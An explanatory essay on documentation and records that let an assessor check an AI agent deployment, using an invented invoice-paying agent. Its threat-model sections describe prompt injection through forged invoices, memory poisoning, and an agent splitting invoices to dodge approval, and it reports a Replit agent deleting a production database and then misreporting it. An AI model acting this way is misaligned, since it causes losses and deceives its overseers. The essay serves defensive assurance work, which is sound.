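# What documentation would let a third party check that an AI agent deployment was safe

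## What the assessor is asked to check

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools, with limited human supervision. A tool can be any software the system can operate, such as a search engine, a customer database, a mail account or a payment service. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents already delete files, send messages and issue payments, so a mistake can do much more damage than a bad piece of text.

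The deployer is the organization that runs an agent and is accountable for it. Deployers tell customers, insurers and regulators that their agents are safe, and most of them cannot check this themselves. They rely on an assessor, a third party who checks the deployer's claims. The assessor works largely from the evidence file, which contains all the documents and records the deployer hands over. Some of that material would help an outsider find out whether the agent is safe, but some only appears useful for this.

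In an invented example, a company uses an agent to read its suppliers' invoices and pay them through the company's bank. The agent handles 6,000 invoices a quarter. Company policy requires a named person to approve each of the 900 invoices over 5,000 euros before payment. The agent pays the other 5,100 on its own. The company says this deployment is safe, and an assessor has to decide whether to believe it.

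### The deployment and its parts

The assessor checks a deployment, which means one agent in use, along with its model, tools, permissions, controls, setting and period of operation. The definition is wide because a deployer may be tempted to answer a question about its agent by forwarding the model developer's safety report, which covers only the model.

The choice of model does matter, because equally competent models can differ widely in safety. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, includes "twin" tasks that measure only whether an agent can do the work. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2% of the twins in the same harness (the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and usually writes its log), but the rates at which attacks succeeded against them differed by 39.3 percentage points.

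Changing the harness can also change the result substantially, even when the model stays the same. *HarnessRisk* (2026) compared 14 combinations of model and harness, and the attack success rate for the same model could differ more than fourfold between harnesses. Agents often acted unsafely while completing their assigned tasks. In *V³AST-Bench*, the harness made more difference for stronger models than for weaker ones, which suggests that better models will not solve the problem. These were staged attacks on test systems, and the size of the effect in an accounts department is unknown. Still, a model's good score in a different harness is weak evidence that the invoice agent is safe.

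Permissions and setting matter because, as *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes, the same command may be safe in a disposable sandbox (an isolated copy where nothing real can break) and unsafe in a production system. Permissions should therefore depend on the arguments of a call, such as payee and amount, as well as on the tool. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) offers some evidence for this. The agents in its tests seldom chose an obviously inappropriate tool. More often they used a reasonable tool on the wrong resource, or on one they had no authority to touch. The payment tool is the right tool for all 6,000 invoices. The error would be in the account number or the amount, and a system description that mentions only "access to payments" omits both.

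*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training cannot make a model stay within its authority, because the text the model reads does not contain what a person has authorized it to do. Software outside the model therefore has to check each action against a known authority. A deployer can write the authority into the model's instructions, for example by forbidding payments above 5,000 euros without approval, but the model also reads invoices, and a forger can add a line to one stating that the finance director has already approved. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) treats this mixing of trusted instructions with outside data as a source of new risk, and regards safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. The claim that training cannot supply safety at all seems too strong, given the 39.3-point gap between two models in one harness.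 Even so, an assessor can inspect a payment system that refuses unapproved orders much more easily than a model's disposition to refuse them.

### Assurance

In assurance, one party makes a statement, an independent party tests it against criteria, and others who could not have done the testing rely on the result. Audits of company accounts work this way. For matters other than past financial statements, accountants use an international standard called ISAE 3000. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarizes the standard as requiring a practitioner to ask, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence for a conclusion can be obtained.

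Either condition could fail for the invoice company. "Our agent is safe" states no criterion for safety, so the assessor first has to turn it into an auditable claim, one specific enough to confirm or refute from records. The bank holds some of the best evidence, and it has no obligation to the assessor unless the company arranges one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies building the most advanced models cannot simply publish everything and let readers judge. Many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise. Public information also rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings. The same reasoning applies to ordinary deployers. The invoice company, for example, cannot publish its suppliers' bank details or the workings of its fraud checks without making fraud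 easier.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Financial auditors, by contrast, have had a long time to settle what a proper audit involves. SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine a company's controls over security and related matters, have an established form but serve a different purpose. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He wants auditors to have access to people above all. Evidence files carry the same risk, since a deployer can give an assessor too many documents to learn anything from.

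Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the surrounding software or the users' behavior changes. The definition of a deployment therefore includes a time period. If the company replaces the model in July, a finding about April to June does not apply to the new model.

### Three kinds of document

An evidence file contains three kinds of documents: statements of intent, descriptions, and records of events. An assessor can easily ask for one kind and accept another.

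A policy is a statement of intent, such as the invoice company's rule that a named person must approve every payment above 5,000 euros. The written rule is not evidence that anyone followed it. The assessor still needs it as the standard to check payments against, because without it an unapproved payment of 8,000 euros would not be a violation.

A system description sets out the model, the tools and the permissions. A threat model sets out what could go wrong, how, and which control should stop it. Both are descriptions, so unlike rules they can be false, and the assessor can compare them with the running system. But they only cover what can happen. Zhao illustrates this limit with a constructed case in which a firm's agent emails documents and the firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's configuration includes an approval step but doesn't limit who may receive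 mail. An auditor can establish from this that the agent could write to anyone, although its task involved a single outside lawyer. The auditor can't establish whether a person approved the emails sent in March, because a configuration contains no emails. Nian and colleagues make the general point that one can inspect code and configuration before deployment, but not behavior.

Test results, approvals, action logs and incident reports all record events, and the assessor has to ask what event each one records. A test result records what the agent did in a test, perhaps with made-up invoices and narrower permissions than in deployment. An approval record may show only that someone clicked a button. A bank statement shows that money left the account. The assessor also has to ask who wrote each record and who could have changed it because, as Zhao argues, a record's trustworthiness depends on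 both. A log written by the agent's own harness comes from the side under examination, unlike a bank statement.

A single file or page can mix all three kinds. For example, the sentence "a manager approves every payment above 5,000 euros" could be a rule, a description of how someone configured the payment software, or a report on last quarter. Only the third reading is about the 900 payments, and only records can support it. The assessor should find out which reading the deployer intends before looking for evidence.

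### The test for compliance theater

The assessor can ask whether any given document in the file would look different if the deployment were unsafe. A document that would look the same even if the agent were paying forged invoices every day is compliance theater, because it satisfies a requirement without helping the assessor tell whether the deployment is safe.

Zhao gives a short proof of the reasoning behind the question, which can be illustrated with the invoice agent. In one possible history of a quarter, a named person approved all 900 large payments. In another history of the same quarter, the agent made 40 of them without approval. If the assessor's records are identical in both, any rule that bases its verdict on those records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that is never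 wrong can only return "undecidable".

Few documents are completely uninformative, so a graded version is useful too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds that a deployment is unsafe after the assessor has seen a document D:

odds after D = odds before D × P(D if unsafe) / P(D if safe)

A document changes the odds only through the last fraction. Suppose the assessor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the deployment is unsafe. If 95% of companies have a written approval policy, whether or not their agents are safe, the fraction is 1 and reading the policy leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose the assessor then matches the bank's list of large payments against independently kept approvals and finds no gaps. If that would happen in 98% of safe deployments and 10% of unsafe ones, the fraction is about 0.1 and the odds drop to roughly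 1 to 39. These percentages are invented, and a real assessor will seldom have good ones, but it is still right to compare how likely the evidence would be in safe and unsafe deployments.

The details of a threat model that the assessor can check against the system are stronger evidence than the document's existence. A careful threat model is some evidence of a careful company, but that evidence is weaker when the document is easy to produce, and a language model can now draft a respectable one with very little help.

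"Unsafe" covers many different failures, so the assessor has to name one before asking whether a document would reveal it. For example, matching bank payments against approvals would reveal a payment that nobody approved, but not that the approver had clicked through all 900 requests without reading any.

A deployer might run ten rounds of tests and hand over only the two that went well. Those records are genuine, and each round could have turned out badly, but the file would have looked the same with a worse agent. The assessor therefore needs to check whether the file as a whole, including the choice of what went into it, would have looked different if the agent had been worse.

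None of this requires bad faith. A policy is necessary as a criterion, but it becomes theater when a deployer presents it as proof. Assessors can slip into theater too. Brundage and colleagues list the risk that auditing devolves into a "checkbox exercise" among the urgent challenges for their own proposal.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires documentation and logs for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 11* text, technical documentation must exist before a system goes on the market or into service and must stay up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* text lists what it must contain, including the system's intended purpose, version and interaction with other software. Such systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. According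 to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must monitor the system's operation, assign competent people to oversee it, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, which fall under existing EU product legislation. The stated reason is that standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk systems already in use by then, the duties generally begin only when the design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

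These requirements probably would not apply to the invoice agent. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, but paying suppliers falls under none of them. The law firm Arthur Cox, in its account of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a system cannot be high-risk under the annex if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. The answer might change if the same agent also screened job applicants, since the draft guidelines treat agentic systems as a whole. Other governments offer advice. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, presents a framework in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that recommends safeguards to organizations and under which humans remain ultimately accountable. Zhao notes that even where Article 12 applies, it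 requires logs without naming the records that would settle a particular claim. The invoice company and its assessor will have to decide which records those are.

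## Turning "safe" into a claim that records can settle

The claim "our agent is safe" doesn't specify a criterion for safety or a period, so two careful assessors could read the invoice company's evidence file and reach opposite conclusions. One might count a single unapproved payment as unsafe, while the other might count only a loss above some amount.

The New Zealand text of ISAE 3000, XRB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2014), requires the criteria accountants use in these engagements to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results, and "safe" fails that condition. If the client won't fix unsuitable criteria, practitioners must refuse the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it.

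Under the same standard, a practitioner may use criteria written for a single engagement instead of criteria from a law or a recognized body, as long as the result does not mislead the people who will rely on it. The invoice company, which has no accepted standard for safe agents to borrow, can therefore write its own criteria.

### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao adapts the standard's conditions for accepting a job to AI agents. A claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

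- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the assessor can obtain from named writers
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The policy corresponds to the accountant's criteria, the actions and period to the subject matter, and the records to the evidence. The deployer and the assessor set all four before anyone looks at the records. Otherwise the deployer can adjust the claim to fit them. If three payments had no approval, the invoice company might say the rule was never meant for long-standing suppliers, and nobody could show that it had just invented the exception.

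Many claims have the form "every action in scope met the policy", and Zhao gives a single rule for judging them, with three verdicts. The claim is contradicted when the records show that an action in scope broke the policy. It is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the assessor names the missing record.

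*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to test a language model before relying on it to judge from the logs whether each action complied. The researchers built a simulated flight-booking agent with 20 policies and had a language model judge compliance with four of them. Two people labeled 208 of the judged cases and agreed almost perfectly, but the model matched their consensus in only 39.6%. One of the four policies required the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changed a booking, and none of the violations of this policy that the model flagged in the labeled sample was real. When the researchers trained a second model to find violations, the judge's count for this policy rose from 133 to 302, and a fixed rule applied to the same records confirmed none of them. This was one judge in one simulation, and a better judge might do well. Still, a rule such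 as "the approval time is earlier than the payment time" gives every assessor the same answer, so it is the better choice wherever a policy can be checked that way.

### Six common claims

Zhao applies the method to six claims that deployers often make. Two terms help explain them. A grant is a permission that an authorization server issues and records, and it specifies what the agent may do. A second writer is a party outside the agent and its harness, such as a bank or a mail gateway, that keeps its own record of the agent's actions.

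| Claim | Records that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records that identify the model, the tool definitions and each control, such as the approval gate, for comparison with the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model also covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged." | The agent's log, including details such as the recipient, and a second writer's record that every relevant action must reach, compared in both directions | Whether some action bypassed every recorded path |
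| "A person approves every external transmission." | For each transmission, a grant that a person approved, that covers its details and that was valid at the time | What the approver understood; who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text and version in force, applied to the action and approval records above | Rules that depend on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
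| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and a checkpoint of the log that another party holds; for completeness, a second writer's record | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege" (permissions beyond what a task needs). | The exact versions tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeat run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

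The right-hand column keeps people from overstating a verdict when they repeat it. If the assessor finds that a person approved every payment, a salesperson may soon tell customers that a person checked every payment, which nobody has established. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) similarly proposes that each claim about evidence should come with a statement of its assumptions and of what it does not establish.

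Zhao illustrates the evaluation claim with a test of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of rules for spotting excessive permissions scored 0.654 overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Simply flagging every configuration scored 0.601, and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six sources. A deployer could truthfully report the 0.654, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it without the baseline.

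### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao works through one claim using invented records. The firm from the earlier example, whose agent emails documents, states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts a single approval for a batch of documents.

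The relevant records are the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The verdict depends on which of these logs the assessor has and what they contain.

In State A the assessor has only the configuration, which contains no emails, so the March claim is undecidable.

State B concerns one email for which all the records exist. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery four seconds later, to the same recipient and with a matching hash. The agent's log agrees with both. This email complied with P-7, but the March claim remains unsettled until the assessor has matched every other delivery.

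In State C, the agent sent an attachment to a press address on 6 March. Its log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window but names no grant. The gateway's records confirm the delivery. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant that covers the email. The email therefore broke P-7, which contradicts the March claim. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the records show only that nobody authorized it in the way the policy requires.

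In State D, the agent's log again lists no grant for an email, but the server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration. A valid grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable rather than a violation. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

In State E, the agent's log has valid signatures and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 applies only to what the agent sent, so the verdict on that email is undecidable until a record identifies the sender.

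A firm might prefer the verdicts in States D and E to the one in State C, and so have a reason to keep poor logs. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle a claim. The deployer should bear it, because it decides what to log and how long to keep the logs. Accountants already work roughly this way. Under XRB's text, a practitioner who can't get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. An assessor should therefore report "undecidable" as a failure to support the claim, and a customer may reasonably treat it as bad news.

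The case is a teaching example, and Zhao has not tested the method. It could be tested by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some fields or logs, and counting how often assessors still reached the correct verdict.

### Why one exception is enough

One email was enough to settle the March claim in State C, but the claim stayed open in State B even though the email there was fully documented. Zhao proves that this asymmetry is general, assuming that second writers record accurately and that the deployer may omit actions but never invents them. If the records show an action in scope, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records. Supporting the claim requires records that would have revealed any violation. If the agent could have made one more unapproved payment without changing any independent record,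 no reliable rule can return "supported", so the agent's own log is never enough by itself to support the claim.

As the difference between States C and D shows, a missing grant counts as a violation, and so contradicts the claim, only if the log that should contain it is complete.

For the invoice company, a single large payment on the bank's list could contradict the claim if a complete log of granted approvals has no entry for it. Supporting the claim would require all 900 large payments, each with its approval, and a reason to believe that the agent had no other bank account to pay from. The assessor therefore needs evidence of coverage, meaning that the record includes every relevant action.

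Brömme offers a simple measure:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that should have left a record, and M is the number that did. N must come from outside the log being checked, because otherwise an event missing from the log would be missing from both numbers. Suppose the agent's log lists 870 large payments, all with approvals, but the bank's records show 900. Coverage (M/N) is 96.7% using the bank's count, which leaves 30 payments to explain, but would appear to be 100% using the log's count.

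Sampling isn't enough to verify a claim about every payment. If 3 of the 900 payments lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would miss all three about 81% of the time. Auditors sample because checking everything by hand is expensive, but software can check all 900 payments against the approvals in moments.

ISAE 3000 tells practitioners to consider materiality, roughly whether an error is large enough to affect the decisions of those who rely on the report. It also lets them give a qualified conclusion, which approves a statement "except for" a named problem. An accountant might therefore object that one unapproved payment of 5,010 euros hardly matters. Zhao leaves materiality aside. A company that would accept a few exceptions can write that into its claim, for example by promising approval for at least 895 of the 900 payments, but it has to do so before anyone counts the approvals.

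### When a field is missing

A log can list every action and still lack the detail needed to settle the claim. Nian and colleagues list five questions that an auditor must be able to answer about an action, each tied to a dimension of auditability. Action recoverability is whether the auditor can reconstruct what happened, which is impossible if the log shows a payment without its amount. Lifecycle coverage is whether the record includes the action's context, including retries and approvals. A log of only successful payments would not show that a control blocked a payment and the agent tried again with a different amount. Policy checkability is whether the record can show that the action complied with policy. Responsibility attribution is whether the auditor can trace the action back through any other agents or tools to the person who started it. Evidence integrity is whether anyone could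 have changed the record since it was written.

Their result on policy checkability applies to structural policies, meaning rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. If even one field that a policy needs is missing from all the relevant records, the policy is undecidable, however many events the log contains. The proof is short because they define a policy as decidable only when the records together supply every field it needs. They admit that the result is not deep, but it has practical consequences. Suppose the invoice company's approval records give the approver, the time and the invoice number, but not the amount. The agent then pays 58,000 euros on an invoice for 5,800. Nobody can tell from the approval record which amount the approver agreed to.

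The result is slightly too strict for an assessor. If a complete approval log shows no approval for a payment, the payment broke the rule, even though the log doesn't record approved amounts. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, handle such cases by marking each basic fact as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the remaining conditions for later checking. A missing field therefore always prevents the records from supporting a claim, but they can sometimes still contradict it.

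Garg and colleagues also show how much a real policy can leave to human judgment. They examined 84 clauses about transmitting patient information in the US health privacy rule. They estimated that software could settle every condition in only 17 of the clauses, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Some conditions depend on beliefs, such as whether a hospital thought a death was suspicious. A company writing its own payment policy, by contrast, can choose conditions that its records can settle.

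The deciding fact may also be one the agent never saw. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built test cases in which an action looked proper and the user had approved it, but it broke a policy because of facts hidden from the agent. A filter that examined only the content of the actions judged 68.8% of cases correctly, compared with 93.0% for a checker with access to the hidden facts. An agent's log is unlikely to contain such facts, so the invoice company's assessor may need the list of approved suppliers as it stood on the day of each payment.

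Following published guidance does not guarantee that a record has the right fields either. Zhao points to a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A filled-in field can also be false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 defective versions of three invented decision records and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It would also have accepted a completely false record.

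### Rewriting the invoice claim

The invoice company tells its customers, "a person approves every large payment". An auditable version could read: "Every payment the agent made from 1 April to 30 June 2026 on an invoice above 5,000 euros met version 4 of our payment policy." Each of the four elements takes some work.

The policy has to define "large", "person" and "approves". In version 4, someone on the finance department's list of approvers must approve a grant before the bank carries out the payment. The grant must name the supplier's account, the amount and the invoice number. The threshold applies to the whole invoice because, if it applied to each transfer, the agent could pay an 8,000-euro invoice in two halves without asking anyone.

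The scope covers payments that the agent started from any company account, dated by when the bank carried them out. It excludes payments that staff make by hand. The agent needs its own login at the bank so that the assessor can tell the two apart and avoid the shared-account problem of State E.

The main records are the bank's payment list and the authorization server's log of grants. The assessor should get the list directly from the bank. The company's IT department runs the server, and its finance team runs the agent. Both answer to the same management, so the server's log is weaker independent evidence than the bank's list. The assessor also needs the original invoices from the mail archive, because the bank's list shows transfers but not what they were for.

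The decision rule follows Zhao's three verdicts. The claim is supported if the bank's list is complete and every payment in scope has a valid grant with the same account and amount. It is contradicted if any payment has no such grant in a complete log. Suppose 897 payments match and 3 do not. If the server's log has no gaps, the claim is contradicted. If the log is missing an afternoon on which someone could have approved all three, the claim is undecidable, and the assessor identifies that afternoon as the gap. The company and the assessor should also agree beforehand how to treat bank fees and currency conversion, to avoid disputes over differences of a few cents.

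### Whether narrow claims add up to safety

The rewritten claim is much narrower than "our agent is safe". It doesn't cover the 5,100 payments that the agent makes alone, so a forged invoice for 4,900 euros would not affect the verdict. Neither would a forged invoice for 9,000 euros that a busy manager approved. A company could write twenty such claims, submit only the ones it expected to pass, and have an assessor support every claim submitted while its agent lost money every week.

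ISAE 3000 addresses part of this problem. Under XRB's text, a practitioner can report on one aspect of a larger subject, but may then have to state in the report that it doesn't cover the whole. The practitioner may also need to consider whether the client has left out more significant parts with worse results. An engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the people who will rely on the report helped to choose the criteria. The invoice company's customers and insurer should therefore help choose which claims the assessor checks, and they would probably ask about the 5,100 small payments first.

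Even well-chosen claims do not show that a deployment was safe without an argument that together they cover the serious ways it could do harm. Deployers usually present this argument as a safety case. Someone who disagrees can then challenge a specific point in it, for example by asking which claim would fail if a supplier's bank details changed overnight.

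## The system description and the threat model

To judge whether the invoice company's claims cover the serious ways its agent could do harm, an assessor needs to know what the agent can reach and what could go wrong. The assessor should be able to learn this from the system description and the threat model, but errors in the description carry over into the threat model. If the description omits a tool that can change suppliers' bank details, the threat model will probably omit the fraud the tool makes possible.

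### What the description has to fix

Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft standard (AI 300-1) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), require a model's documentation to contain enough information to determine whether a given model is the one described. The same test suits a whole deployment. An assessor with the description in one hand and access to the running system should be able to tell whether they match. For the invoice agent, that takes at least the following:

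| Part | What to record | Change that should trigger a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings | The vendor replaces the version |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Full text, with a version number | Any edit that affects payments |
| Tools | Each tool and its schema, which defines the inputs it accepts | A new tool, or a new input to an old one |
| Credentials | Each account or key the agent uses, and its scope (what it permits) | A wider scope |
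| Memory | What the agent keeps between invoices, and who can add to it | A new source of entries |
| Other agents | Which agents can exchange messages with it | A new connection |
| Approval gates | Which software holds a payment back, and at what amount | A new threshold or exception |
| Hosting | Where the agent runs, its network access and any shared services | A move, or a new shared service |

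A tool's schema can matter more than its name. If a payment tool accepts any account number, the agent can copy a forged one from an invoice. The agent can't do this if the tool accepts only a supplier's ID and the payment software looks up the account. Hosting also matters because a shared service can connect systems that their operators believe are isolated, as a shared package store did at OpenAI.

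Approval gates are easy to describe too vaguely. In a comment to NIST, Zhao proposed that documentation state what determines whether an action the model produces takes effect. For the invoice agent, this could be the bank, the authorization server or just a sentence in the system prompt. "Large payments require approval" would accurately describe all three, although a forged invoice might cause the agent to ignore the sentence in the prompt.

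Some deployers may not know which model they are using. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, reports that HubSpot Breeze, a platform for building business agents, selects the model automatically. A company that built its invoice agent on such a platform would need the platform's records to find out which model read a given invoice.

The company can give each combination of model, prompt, tools, permissions and gates its own version number, and record that number with every payment. If the records show that version 12 handled 5,200 of the quarter's invoices and version 13 handled 800, but the description covers only version 12, the assessor has no description of the system that handled those 800 invoices. Version numbers can miss a change if a vendor alters a model without changing its name, so the company should also ask the vendor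 for a fixed version or for notice of changes.

The company should decide in advance which changes require a new review, because people who want to make a change tend to see it as minor. The assessor can then compare the history of changes with the reviews to find any change that went live without a required review.

### What templates require and developers disclose

NIST's draft would not require the company to document most of this. It covers only datasets and models, and leaves whole AI systems to future work because NIST considers documentation practices at that level "less mature". Amironesei and Dunietz use "model" to mean only the architecture and parameters, so even a filter that screens the model's output falls outside the template. The template requires only one of its eight fields, the model's identity. It recommends another, on governance, and leaves the other six optional, including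 evaluation. A default profile extends the template to cover more detail, but organizations may modify or replace the profile.

Profiles can add to the base template but can't relax it. Zhao notes that approval gates and execution policies still have no defined field. The draft lets a company add its own field, but a company could also omit its gates and all its tools from its description and still conform. The draft may change, since NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and has not issued a revision yet.

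Annex IV of the EU AI Act is a better starting point because it concerns the whole system. It covers how the current version relates to earlier ones and how the system interacts with other AI systems and ordinary software. The annex probably doesn't bind the invoice company, but the company can borrow its headings. It would still have to decide how much detail to give, because "interacts with the bank's payment software" is true whether the agent can pay 50 euros or 5 million.

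A company that buys its agent can't count on the vendor's public documents to supply missing information. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025, and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of the missing entries concerned safety, where 135 of 240 were empty. Business platforms did worst, with 66% of their safety entries missing, compared with 44% for chat products.

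Only four of the 30 agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card, a developer's published safety report, that covered the agent as well as the underlying model. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23.

These figures measure disclosure and are weak evidence of how safe the agents are. The researchers ran no tests, and according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A vendor may well have documents that it shows to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and the assessor should ask for them. The Index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use, so deployments like the invoice agent could be better or worse documented. Staufer and colleagues describe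 a deployed business agent as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed. The invoice company therefore has to write the description of its own deployment, with the vendor's help on the parts it can't see.

### Writing the threat model

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, builds threat modeling around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. An assessor mostly checks the team's answer to the last question.

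A useful entry in a threat model names an asset, an actor who could harm it, the route, the control that should stop the harm, and the risk that remains. Adding a test to each entry makes it much easier to check. The invoice company's threat model might include these four entries:

| Route | Asset and actor | Control | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | The company's money; a forger who writes "our bank details have changed" on an invoice | The payment software pays only accounts in the supplier register | Forged invoices with new account numbers | A registered supplier bills for goods it never sent |
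| Excess permissions | The supplier register; anyone whose text the agent reads | The agent's credentials can read the register but not change it | An attempted change using those credentials | Staff who can edit the register make a fraudulent change |
| Misaligned behavior | The approval rule; the agent, when told to clear a backlog | The authorization server adds up all payments on an invoice before applying the threshold | An overdue invoice for 8,000 euros with no approver available | The agent enters one invoice under two numbers |
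| Other agents | The company's money; a purchasing agent that confirms deliveries | The payment software checks the warehouse's own records | A false delivery confirmation | The warehouse's records are wrong |

The forger has no right to make payments but the agent does, so anyone who can steer the agent can use its permissions. OWASP calls this the confused deputy problem. It recommends giving an agent only the permissions its work requires, and checking whether the person behind a request is allowed to make it. The advice is harder to apply to the invoice agent because suppliers send documents rather than requests, and the agent has to read them all.

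Threat models that consider only attackers miss misaligned behavior. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes how an agent from the coding company Replit invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. A control that relies on the agent to report its own mistakes would not have caught this.

### The OWASP list

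In December 2025 OWASP published a list of ten risks for AI agents, its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect most of the entries to real incidents or demonstrated attacks. Here each entry has an invented example from the invoice company:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent email out earlier invoices |
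| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent pays the same invoice twice with a tool it may use |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent picks up a manager's login, and with it the power to approve |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An update to an outside invoice-reading tool contains harmful instructions |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs a script from an attachment |
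| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | A false note about a supplier's account stays in memory for weeks |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A forger impersonates the purchasing agent |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's wrong exchange rate spreads to three others |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An approver trusts the agent's statement that it checked the supplier |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent splits invoices to stay below the approval threshold |

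The list helps an assessor find gaps in the company's threat model. For example, they could see within a few minutes that the threat model omits false memory entries even though the agent has a memory.

Working through the headings one at a time can miss real attacks, which can combine several of them. In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI09, a false memory entry influences an assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant calls the payment safe because it has "verified" the policy requirements, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. The company might have adequate individual controls for memory and approvals and still lose the money if the approver sees only the agent's summary. A good threat model would follow this attack from the false entry to the payment.

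### Threat lists and hazard analysis

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes traditional threat modeling as breaking a system into components and looking for threats at the boundaries between them. Safety engineers often start instead with the losses they want to prevent, as in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. STPA analysts then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller gets. Finally, they ask how each control action could be unsafe and what could cause that.

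STPA has four standard ways for an action to be unsafe. Applied to "pay this supplier", they give:

- The agent doesn't pay when it should, and a supplier stops deliveries.
- The agent pays when it shouldn't, for example on a forged invoice.
- The agent pays at the wrong time or in the wrong order, such as before the approval arrives.
- A payment continues too long, as when a monthly transfer outlives its contract.

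Only the forged invoice requires an attacker. The method can also reveal losses that occur when every component works as designed. Suppose a manager approves a payment on Monday, the supplier closes its account on Tuesday, and the agent pays on Wednesday using Monday's details. The approval was valid, the agent followed it, and the bank carried out the order, but the system lacked feedback from the supplier register between approval and payment.

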